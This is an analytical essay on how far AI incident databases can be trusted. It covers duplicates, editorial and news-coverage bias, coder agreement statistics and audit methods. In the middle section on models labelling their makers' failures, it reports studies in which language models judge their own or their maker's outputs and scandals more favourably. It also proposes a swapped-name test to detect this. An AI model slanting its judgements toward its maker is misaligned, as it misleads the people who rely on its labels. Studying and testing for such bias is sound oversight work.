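Two of the three composites produced nearly all of that increase. One was based on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The other was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. But a user can show such signs without a chatbot having done anything wrong, so that figure does not answer the question the researchers asked. (The third composite, a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, added little.)

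Under the AIID's October 2026 guide, editors should normally file a study of a general pattern as an issue, not an incident, and should leave out errors that occur only in testing. By that standard, as many as half of the 12 matches may not belong among the incidents. One misfiled composite can add more victims than all the other entries combined, so anyone totaling victims from the AIID should read the largest entries first.

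For this question, the much smaller AIID held twice as many individual cases as AIM, but AIM contains many incidents that the other databases lack. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged AIM with the AIID and AIAAIC, using records up to early September 2026. They screened AIM's entries for actual harm in which AI had played a part, and combined duplicates. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 incidents, and AIM added another 6,129, more than twice as many. AIM had already listed 14,530 incidents and hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted them earlier in 2026, so most of its entries did not count as additional incidents.

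Duplicates can also hide how much is missing. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolate from OpenAI's published figures to estimate that chatbots mishandled about 4 million such conversations with US users in 2025. The estimate is rough, and most of those conversations probably never led to an injury, whereas the databases mostly hold cases that did. Still, a handful of cases can't be close to a full count of what the researchers were asking about.

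Better filtering could remove many of the composites. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset built from news in several languages that separates reports of events from general discussion before grouping them. To count as a report of an event, an article must identify who was involved, the kind of incident, the AI system that played a part, and either when or where it happened. The software then looks for duplicates among the 150 reports with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar event details, while AIM checks ten summaries. The event criteria would exclude an essay on the dangers of chatbots, but also a story in which a doctor describes several unnamed patients harmed by unnamed chatbots. Such a story may be the only public trace of harm that the patients want to keep private.

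### One editor and most of the reports

Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anonymous contributors sent 934 of them, and 123 named contributors sent the rest. The AIID credits one named contributor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports, or about 57% of the total. The other 122 averaged about 13 each.

The database has become more dependent on Atherton over time. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that he had contributed 149 of the database's 657 incidents, or 23%, as of May 2024. His total has since reached 902. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted them, which suggests that he supplied roughly nine in ten of those added between the two counts. Khoa Lam, the second-largest named contributor of new incidents, has the same total as in May 2024, 93.

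Atherton is also one of only two people who decide which submissions become incidents, and he co-wrote the rules for deciding. One advantage is that an editor who has handled thousands of reports will remember when a new story resembles an earlier one, and will probably apply the rules more evenly than 123 occasional volunteers would. Without him, the database would also be much smaller. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors send in an article about an incident when they happen to read one. Atherton, by contrast, described in his roundup how he followed a lead through Kosovo's local press.

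The drawback is that the database reflects his habits. If he rarely reads the press of some country, that country will appear to have few incidents, and users won't be able to tell why from the data. If he takes three months off, AI may appear to have become safer. Consistency doesn't help with either problem, because judgements can be consistently wrong. The guide warns editors against favouring English-language stories and against accepting weak allegations that fit what they already believe about a company. It recommends searching local and non-English sources and looking for contrary reporting. These remedies are sensible, but they rely on editors to notice what they have missed or misjudged.

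AIM uses software to apply the same steps to every cluster, so it has no similar bottleneck. But it depends in much the same way on Event Registry's choice of sources and on a few language models from one company.

### Whose harm makes the news

Agarwal and Nene also found that the United States accounted for 46.9% of 905 incidents in AIAAIC, which records countries. The United Kingdom accounted for 6.5%, China for 5.9%, and India, the world's most populous country, for 2.3%. The AIID did not record countries, but its leading sources were all British or American. The most common were The Guardian (143 reports), The Verge (95) and The New York Times (94).

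Some of this imbalance could be real, since American companies build and use a great deal of AI. But India had about a twentieth as many recorded incidents as the United States, and a difference in harm probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A reporter in New York is more likely to hear about a wrongful arrest in Detroit than about one in Patna, and an editor who reads English is more likely to find the story about Detroit.

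Coverage of companies is skewed too. As of May 2024, Tesla had deployed the AI in 39 of the AIID's incidents, Facebook in 36 and Google in 28. Famous companies attract reporters, and they also have more products and more users, so a high count is weak evidence that a company is careless. The most worrying firms may be missing from the database altogether. For example, a small supplier of tenant-screening software could wrongly reject thousands of people without any journalist hearing of it.

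Research on harm to workers shows how news coverage can distort the data on a category of incidents. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both databases in August 2024, before AIM adopted its present methods. AIM had a label for affected workers, which returned 600 US entries from the previous 19 months. The AIID had no such label, so Ledford searched its news reports for terms such as "hiring" and "worker death" and read the results. Of the AIID's 721 incidents, 57 involved harm that AI had already done to workers.

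AIM had marked 35% of its 600 entries as future threats, and its label also covered people who build AI systems. In arts and entertainment, 70% of the entries about workers concerned the future. Ledford thinks that AIM probably overrepresents this industry, whose Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage. An official who relied on AIM might conclude that actors and screenwriters were the workers most at risk, when they may only have received the most news coverage.

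Even finding the relevant incidents in the AIID took a lot of judgement. Ledford's search for "scheduling" returned six incidents, all concerning labour, but these were only a small part of the 57. A search for "compensation" returned 33 incidents, 11 of them relevant. Ledford concluded that neither database was detailed or reliable enough to support policy on protecting workers.

Harm that develops slowly is the hardest kind to find in news reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from AIM, AIAAIC and the AIID. The paper cautions that these sources favour sudden, alarming events that end up in court. A child may gradually become dependent on a chatbot without any single event that a journalist would report. Every account in the study also came from a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, rather than from a child.

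News coverage may also decline as AI becomes ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but suggests that the AIID may increasingly miss incidents because failures no longer seem newsworthy. The paper doesn't measure this effect. If it is real, the most common failures could become the least likely to be recorded.

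### Events that are hard to count

Some events would be hard to count even if journalists covered them perfectly. Paeth and colleagues, who are editors and researchers at the AIID, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations ruined some families financially, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned.

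The AIID lists all of this as Incident 101. An editor trying to record it precisely would have trouble with almost every field. It is unclear when the authorities began to use the faulty parts of the algorithm, so the incident has no obvious start. It has no obvious end either, since a child who grew up in foster care may feel the effects for life. The editors could also have treated the harm to each family as a separate incident. In a count of incidents, a single entry gives the scandal the same weight as one car running a red light. An entry for every family would show the scale better, but the Netherlands might then appear to be the most dangerous place in the world for AI, mainly because investigators there had uncovered what happened.

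Paeth and colleagues describe other cases with similar problems. A translation program can make the same sexist error for thousands of people who never discuss it with each other. YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result, which might harm a society without clearly harming any one viewer. Sometimes the facts no longer exist because nobody kept the logs or somebody destroyed them, and even a law requiring companies to report every incident would not recover them.

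Missing dates are common even in simpler cases. When Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, they could find the date the harm began for only 1,036. For the other 865, or 46%, they had to use the date listed in the database.

The AIID's current rules allow a partial solution. If a disinformation campaign includes a fake video that caused separate, well-documented damage, editors can create linked entries for the campaign and the video. The separate entry makes the video easier to find, but anyone who adds up the entries will count the video twice, this time because editors deliberately created both. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to treat the AIID as a map of documented events, not a census.

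### When a news outlet is suing the company

Some outlets that report on OpenAI, including The New York Times and Mother Jones, are in a copyright dispute with it, either directly or through a parent company. An article may disclose the lawsuit, but someone who works from a list of incidents may never open the article and so miss the disclosure.

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to consider whether a source is the developer, the harmed party, an opposing party or a journalist. An outlet that is suing OpenAI counts as both a journalist and an opposing party. Its owners would benefit if the public and the courts thought worse of the company. That doesn't show its reporters slant their stories, and many newspapers try to keep their owners' business interests out of the newsroom.

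Excluding these outlets would be a mistake. The Times was among the AIID's three largest sources in 2024, and its reporting corrected Uber's account of the red-light case. Excluding them would also make OpenAI's failures harder to document than those of a rival that no newspaper had sued.

A better approach is to keep the articles and record the lawsuit alongside them, including the date it began, because stories published before the dispute raise less concern. Editors can then check the evidence for each claim. If an article links to a court filing, they can read the filing, and the outlet's interests hardly matter. If it relies on an anonymous employee's opinion that OpenAI was reckless, they should look for a second source with no stake in the case, and attribute the opinion to the outlet if they can't find one. Editors should apply the same rule to an outlet that sells its articles to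 an AI company, because the outlet has a reason to cover that company gently.

Copyright incidents need stricter treatment. If the Times reports that OpenAI copied its articles without permission, the newspaper is both the source and the alleged victim. Editors should treat its account like any other claimant's, and look to the court's findings or to reporting by outlets not involved in the dispute.

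AIM has no editor to make these distinctions. An article from a newspaper that is suing OpenAI counts as much as any other, and it may be one of the three articles an OpenAI model uses to write the summary. The OECD could keep a public list of outlets that have lawsuits or licensing deals with AI companies, and have the software add a note whenever an entry uses one of them as a source.

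## Do different people and AI models classify the same incident the same way?

After an event enters a database, a person or a program usually labels it with the type of harm, its severity and its cause. A chart showing that severe harm is rising counts these labels. If two careful readers would label the same report differently, the chart depends partly on who did the labelling. Often an AI model does the labelling, and the report may mention the company that made the model.

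### Why 85% agreement can be unimpressive

Suppose two people, working separately, mark each of 100 incidents as serious or not serious:

| | Second coder: serious | Second coder: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: serious | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First coder: not serious | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 85 incidents, but that much agreement is easy to reach because most incidents in this sample are not serious. Someone who marked every incident "not serious" without reading any reports would also agree with the first coder on 85.

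Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement between two coders, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would match if each kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random. Here both would say "serious" for 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of incidents and "not serious" for 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, so they would agree 71% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which means the coders achieved a little less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The person who opened no reports would get a kappa of zero.

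The low score reflects a real problem, because the coders agreed on only 10 of the 25 incidents that at least one of them called serious. Serious incidents are the ones most readers care about.

By a common convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These names can mislead, because kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the two coders had agreed on 40 serious incidents and 45 others, and disagreed on the other 15, split 5 and 10 as before, they would still agree 85% of the time, but kappa would be 0.70. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappas across studies. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends publishing both a raw and a chance-corrected measure of agreement, with confidence intervals and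 the number of cases in each category.

In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), language models voted on whether AI incidents involved people relying too heavily on AI. One of the paper's authors then labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the votes and agreed with the models on 78. The kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53. The models and the author each found 37 cases of overreliance, but only 26 of these were the same incidents. The paper describes this agreement as good enough to show broad trends but not to compare rates between categories.

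Severity usually has more than two levels, and confusing level 1 with level 4 is worse than confusing 2 with 3. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

A disagreement of three levels counts three times as much as a disagreement of one level with linear weights, and nine times as much with quadratic weights. Two coders who often differ by one level but never by more can therefore get a high agreement score with quadratic weights even if they rarely choose the same level.

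### Ten incidents, two reviewers and eight models

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label every incident it takes from the AIID. The 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have used its results. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared such labels with the judgement of two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research.

The reviewers read the original reports on ten incidents, at least one from each of the tracker's seven risk domains. They worked separately, followed the model's instructions, and used no outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for every rating. Eight models labelled the same incidents: four from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), two from Google (Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B), one from OpenAI (GPT-5.2) and one from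 the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Kimi K2.5). The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

| Taxonomy | What the labeller decides | Models' results with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious the harm was, for each of ten types of harm | Several matched or beat the human baseline |
| EU AI Act risk level | Which of the law's risk tiers applies | Four of the eight scored below chance |
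| Causal | Among other things, when the harm arose and whether anyone intended it | All beat the baseline |
| Domain | Which of seven broad risks was involved | Most were close to the baseline |
| Subdomain | Which of 24 narrower risks was involved | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

The human baseline is how well the two reviewers agreed before their discussion. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. For the other three taxonomies, whose categories have no natural order, MIT used the percentage of exact matches.

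Four models scored below chance on the EU risk level: Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and both of Google's. MIT asked Opus 4.6 to read all the models' reasoning, paying particular attention to ratings that differed from the consensus, and to suggest five clarifications to the instructions. The researchers tested the clarifications individually and then together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

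MIT concludes that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline, but the pilot supports only a much weaker claim. MIT plans to relabel the whole AIID with an updated model and instructions.

Two experts who rated severity from the same reports under the same instructions reached a kappa of only 0.31, which is a low baseline. The instructions or the reports must leave a lot of room for interpretation. A model that matches the experts may be just as unreliable as they were, and a different pair of reviewers might have produced a noticeably different set of "correct" answers.

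The comparison also favored the models. MIT compared the reviewers with each other, but compared the models with the reviewers' consensus, which presumably contained fewer mistakes because it was reached through discussion. For example, if two reviewers each answered a yes-or-no question correctly 75% of the time, their errors were unrelated, and "yes" and "no" were equally common, they would agree 62.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.25. If discussion always led them to the right answer, a model that was right 65% of the time would have a kappa of 0.30 against their consensus, which is above the human baseline even though the model is less accurate than either reviewer.

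Another problem with the EU risk level result is that MIT revised the instructions using the same ten incidents on which it then reported the score. Trying several versions and keeping the best one tends to raise the score even if none is a real improvement. If six sets of instructions each had a true accuracy of 60%, with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one would get eight or more out of ten right is about two in three. MIT's versions had an additional advantage because Opus 4.6, the model with the best final score, wrote the clarifications after seeing where the models had gone wrong. MIT acknowledges that it developed the instructions on this sample and plans to check them against a separate set of incidents.

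Ten incidents is also a very small sample. For the domain, subdomain and EU taxonomies, changing one label moves the exact-match score by ten percentage points. Harm severity has 100 ratings, but they come from only ten incidents, so one confusing report can affect ten ratings.

### Other comparisons of people and models

Mengesha and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They treated the model as one more coder and compared it with each person separately, just as they compared the people with one another. The coders decided whether incidents matched a question about injuries from driverless cars or one about chatbots and self-harm:

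| Question | Average kappa between people | Average kappa between the model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car injuries (three people) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots and self-harm (four people) | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model did worse than these averages suggest on whether the relevant kind of harm had occurred in the driverless-car cases. People agreed with one another at 0.80 on that question, but the model agreed with them at only 0.51. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check, and it covered one run of one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One person agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot question, and the researchers suspect that this person may have seen the model's labels.

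In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from earlier spot checks of the MIT tracker that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few were much further off. Mylius, who built the tool, advised readers to treat its trends as illustrative.

People also find some labels harder than others. Coders for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* independently labelled 150 of its 1,331 incidents involving children. They reached acceptable agreement on the type of harm, but only moderate agreement on how the AI had failed and which cases to flag as the worst. News stories usually describe who was hurt in more detail than what went wrong in the software, so coders have to guess more about the software. Counts by type of harm are therefore likely to be more reliable than counts by cause or severity.

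### When a company's model labels the company's failures

AIM relies on OpenAI models and the MIT tracker relies on an Anthropic model, and both companies appear in the incident data. The text a model was trained on might lead it to classify its maker's incidents more leniently, even if nobody intended this.

A small but consistent bias of this kind would be hard to detect in the labels when human experts agree as weakly on severity as MIT's reviewers did. If a model rated an event's severity 2 where another would choose 3, a reader who disagreed could put it down to ordinary error.

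#### Do models prefer their own writing?

Most research on this kind of bias asks whether models give higher marks to text they wrote themselves when grading. Many early studies found that they did, but much of what those studies measured now looks like poor judging. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) observed that a model that cannot solve a problem is also bad at grading answers to it, and will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. They replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and found that the grader usually chose that one just as often. On average, poor judging accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the earlier findings were still statistically significant.

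Some bias remained, and other studies have found models biased both for and against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. More capable models were not consistently less biased.

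In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI graders favour answers from related models. In all four model families they tested, graders supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than graders from other families did. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since the graders also found text from their own family easier to predict.

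When a model labels incident reports, a preference for its own prose is probably less relevant than the effect of being told who produced something, because journalists write most of the reports. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then to grade all the selections. The models wrote no prose, so they could not recognise their own style. When the graders did not know who had made a selection, they showed no overall preference for their own, after the researchers allowed for quality and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same marks. But the average score was about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the instructions described a selection as "your own" than when they attributed it to another model. The effect was about the same whether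 or not the description was true.

An incident report is more like the second case, because it usually names the company.

#### Do models go easy on their makers?

Finke and Casper (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Corporate Loyalty*. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked open-ended questions, such as how a story reflected on the management. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers measured partiality on a scale from 0, where a company's models treat its scandals like any other company's, to 1, where they are as favourable as possible to their own company and as harsh as possible to the others.

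Finke and Casper found that models from four companies favored their makers: xAI (0.148), DeepSeek (0.082), Anthropic (0.047) and OpenAI (0.036). They found no such effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are small, equivalent to less than a fifth of a point on the graders' five-point scale. But incident collections have relied on two of the models tested. GPT-4o, which AIM uses to separate incidents from hazards according to the OECD, scored 0.032. Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker used at the time of the MIT pilot, scored 0.057. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

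A model has less freedom when it chooses a label from a list than when it discusses a scandal. The study offers some reassurance about such constrained tasks, because the models that scored the answers had to follow a written rubric, and none gave noticeably different scores when the story was about its own maker. But these graders were scoring how favorably another model had described a company, not how badly the company had behaved, so even a grader biased toward its maker would have had no obvious reason to shift its scores.

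Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, changed only the company's name. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no difference, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. In another test, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's than to answers labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

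Other experiments suggest that models don't always favour their own company. *The Quiet Bundling* found that neither Claude Code nor Codex gave better marks to code attributed to its own company. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. Even Gemini gave much higher marks to text labelled as Claude's, which looks more like an effect of reputation than of self-interest.

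None of these studies asked a model to label incident reports, so they don't establish whether data from AIM or the MIT tracker is biased in favor of OpenAI or Anthropic. They give some reason to suspect a small bias of this kind in free text, such as the summaries that an OpenAI model writes for AIM, but weaker reason to suspect one in the labels.

### A test with swapped names

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take a set of incident reports, make several copies of each, and change only the company:

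1. Choose reports that would be believable about several companies, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice.
2. Make one version that names OpenAI, one that names Anthropic, one that names Google and one that names an invented company. Change the names of products and executives to match.
3. Have models from at least three makers label every version several times, using the exact instructions of AIM or the MIT tracker.
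4. For each model, compare the labels it gives when the report names its own maker with those it gives when the report names someone else.
5. Check whether models from other makers show the same difference.

The last step is to compare models from different developers, which helps separate a model's bias towards its own developer from the effect of a company's reputation. Suppose OpenAI's model marks 40% of the reports as serious when they name OpenAI and 46% when they name Anthropic, while Google's model marks 44% and 46%. Google's model has a two-point gap in the same direction, so two points of the six-point gap in OpenAI's model may come from something that models in general associate with the names. The other four points are specific to OpenAI's model and would be evidence of favouritism.

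Detecting a difference that small takes many more than ten incidents. If changing the name altered the label on 10% of reports, with a net shift of four percentage points, researchers would need about 500 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. They would need more to show that the shift was larger than the one in other companies' models.

Famous incidents would be a poor choice, because a model may recognise the real event and notice that the company's name is wrong. Anthropic's models already seem quick to doubt bad news about Anthropic. In a keyword search by Finke and Casper, 22% of their answers about Anthropic stories showed signs of suspecting a fabrication, compared with 9% for stories about other companies. Using little-known or invented incidents would avoid some of this. The reports should also state how many people the incident affected, because a model could otherwise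 reasonably assume that a failure at OpenAI reached more people than the same failure at an unknown company.

Researchers should run the test on the complete system that produces the labels. In *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Opus 4.6 chose a Claude model as judge 92% of the time when it ran inside Anthropic's coding tool, even though the instructions recommended a competitor. Without the tool, the same model did so 7% of the time. Researchers would also need to repeat the test whenever the database's model or instructions changed, even after a clean result.

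Human coders should take the test too. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three language models to judge comments that contained faulty reasoning. Each comment came with a label saying that a human, an AI or both had written it, and the labels swayed the people more than the models. Each coder should see only one version of a report, because a person would notice two copies.

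Until somebody runs such a test, a database can take the precaution of replacing every company and product name with a neutral term before the model rates severity, then restoring the names afterwards. The MIT tracker, as Mylius described it in 2025, does something similar by rating severity from a structured list of harms, without the reports' commentary. Hiding names works less well if other details identify the company.

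The other precaution is to use models from several makers. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of security risks, had models from Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek each label 6,639 incidents, and treated a label as uncertain when the models disagreed. If one model favoured its maker, the other two could outvote it, and the disagreement would show people which incidents to read for themselves. But all three models can make the same mistake, especially if they learned from the same news coverage, so their agreement doesn't prove that a label is right.

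## Which checks can show whether an incident dataset is correct and complete?

A swapped-name test can show whether a model's labels favour its maker, but not whether the events happened as described or which events are missing. Financial auditors have the same two problems with a company's accounts. They look for the evidence behind each entry to find false or exaggerated ones, and they look for entries that match outside evidence to find omissions. An audit of an incident database needs both checks, because the database could pass the first with half its incidents missing.

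Before starting, the auditor should save a dated copy of the whole dataset, so that nobody can affect the audit by editing an entry after learning that it is in the sample.

### From the entry back to the evidence

The auditor draws entries at random and compares each one with the best evidence about the event. For the Uber car that ran a red light, that evidence would be the taxi's dashboard video as well as the news articles attached to the entry. Rereading the articles catches copying mistakes, such as the wrong year that the AIID gives for that incident, but not mistakes the journalist made.

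The auditor should decide beforehand what counts as an error and count each kind separately, because an entry can be factually accurate and still not belong in the dataset. Agarwal and Nene, who recommend regular audits of incident databases, examined six AIAAIC entries and found three that might not qualify as AI incidents, depending on the definition. One was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions. They picked the six by filtering for 2024 events marked "Global", so the 50% figure can't be generalized to the rest of the collection.

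A sample with no errors is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. Suppose an auditor checks 60 random entries and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. At p = 4.9% the chance is 5%, so the auditor can rule out error rates above 4.9% with 95% confidence. A rate of 3% is still possible, which would mean 54 wrong entries in a database of 1,800.

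| Entries checked | Highest plausible error rate with no errors found | With one error found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If the sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of entries checked gives nearly the same answer. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 60 entries from AIM's 19,000 are about as informative as 60 from the AIID's 1,800.

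Checking every entry removes sampling error, but the result still depends on how good each check is. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 487 records about AI agents, each of which links to a source and quotes the supporting passage. One person labelled the records, and a second reviewed all of them. That is unusually thorough, but the second reviewer could see the first one's labels and may have been inclined to accept them, so the researchers don't publish a kappa or any other measure of agreement. They also point out that a supporting quotation isn't independent proof that the event happened. An auditor might learn more about the records' accuracy by tracing 60 of them to server logs or court filings than by rereading all 487 quotations.

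### Who draws the sample, and from which entries

If a dataset's compiler chooses which entries are checked, they will tend to choose well-documented ones, perhaps only because those are the easiest to check. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the METR investigation covered less than a third of the relevant activity, though that may only be because of how the company searched.

Regardless of who commissions the audit, someone other than the compiler should therefore draw the sample, using a method that outsiders can repeat. For example, the auditor could publish a numbered list of all entries, wait for the next national lottery draw, and feed the winning numbers into a random-number program that selects from the list. Neither the compiler nor the auditor could then influence which entries are selected.

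A purely random sample also consists mostly of entries that nobody had a reason to distort. Suppose a database has 1,800 entries, 90 of them about companies that sponsor it, and the editors have softened 30 of those 90. One entry in 60 is then wrong, so a random sample of 60 has about a 36% chance of containing no softened entries. If the auditor instead draws 30 entries from the 90 about sponsors and 30 from the other 1,710, the sample will contain about ten softened entries on average and almost certainly several.

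The auditor then has to undo the weighting before quoting an overall error rate. Sponsors account for only 5% of the database, so the estimate is 5% × 33% + 95% × 0%, or about 1.7%, rather than the 17% found in the sample (ten errors in 60). The auditor should publish both the 1.7% and the 33% error rate for sponsors, because someone comparing sponsors with other companies needs the second figure. The extra sampling should also cover the sponsors' competitors, since an editor could help a sponsor by exaggerating a rival's failures.

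### From outside evidence into the dataset

An auditor can test completeness by comparing the database with records that the compiler had no part in making, such as court dockets, insurance claims, hospital files or police reports. Suppose the auditor samples 200 lawsuits over harm from chatbots and finds 50 of the events in the database. The database then covers about 25% of such cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 31%. That figure applies only to harm that led to a lawsuit. Court records omit people who never found a lawyer, and the database probably covers their cases less well.

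An event can be missing because it fell outside the database's definition, because nobody noticed it, or because an editor rejected it. The auditor should therefore ask for the rejected submissions too. Kumar and colleagues could not retrieve a supporting source for 52 leads, so they excluded those leads from all their statistics. That rule is sensible, but editors could also use rejections to hide incidents. If a database had rejected 60% of submissions about its sponsors and 20% of those about other companies, its editors would need to explain the difference.

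The result can depend on what counts as a match. When Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with companies' financial filings, they treated an incident as covered if the filing disclosed the relevant type of risk. They acknowledge that they would have found fewer incidents covered with a stricter comparison of the text. An auditor checking whether a database contains an event should require the same event, with a matching date, place and people, and ask a second person to check doubtful cases.

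#### California's collision reports

Driverless cars offer one of the few chances to compare the AIID with a compulsory record. Companies that test the cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AIID's driverless-car incidents. The AIID had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions.

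The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. News coverage can lag behind a crash, so the researchers also tried shifting one series by up to six months. The highest correlation they found was 0.199, still too weak to distinguish from chance.

The exact figures need checking, because the paper gives the period as 85 months but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The general finding is still believable, and it is unflattering to the AIID, which McGregor, one of the paper's authors, founded. It means that the number of AIID entries in a month was not a reliable guide to the number of collisions. The AIID didn't fail at its own aim, though, since most of these collisions were probably too minor to make the news. The researchers compared only totals, so identifying individual missing crashes would require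 looking up each of the state's reports in the AIID.

The federal crash file needs some preparation before anyone uses it this way. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that the first information in a report may be incomplete or unverified, and that several reports can concern the same crash. An auditor who counted each report as a separate crash would overestimate how many crashes were missing from the database.

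#### Police killings

The most thorough tracing of this kind concerns people killed by the police in the United States. The comparison is useful because police agencies supply the official figures on killings by their own officers, much as AI companies hold the best records of their own failures. In *Policing Police Violence*, Poblete-Cazenave (2026) took nearly 25,000 killings from lists that outsiders had compiled from news stories, public-records requests and other sources. He then searched for each death in the FBI's homicide file, using details such as month, county and the victim's age, sex and race.

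The file listed about 34% of the deaths as police killings and about 7% under other labels, such as "circumstances undetermined". About 60% were missing altogether. An auditor of AI incident data should also search under other headings before declaring a case missing. A company may have filed an injury as a "service complaint", which is a different problem from having no record of it.

### Estimating how many incidents are on no list

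Tracing shows how much of one list appears on another, but some incidents are on neither. Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals they can't see all at once, estimates how many there are in total:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of incidents on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and they share 20. The first list contains 20 of the second list's 50, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, then 60 is 40% of the total, and the total is 150. The two lists together hold 90 different incidents, so about 60 are on neither.

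The calculation is sensitive to matching mistakes. If the auditor missed five of the 20 shared incidents because the lists gave different dates, the estimate would rise from 150 to 200. If the auditor wrongly paired five extra incidents, the estimate would fall to 120.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Suppose there are 300 incidents, the press has covered 100 of them, and both lists draw only on the press. The first list, with 60 incidents, holds 60% of the publicised ones, so it will contain about 30 of the second list's 50. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is the number of publicised incidents and leaves out the other 200. Readers may even take the larger overlap as a sign that the two lists confirm each other.

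The AIID and AIM are in this position because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, both aggregate news reports. Applying the formula to them would at best estimate how many AI incidents have made the news. Counting the duplicates within one collection doesn't help either. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates, but they warn that these duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed.

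#### A case with two official lists

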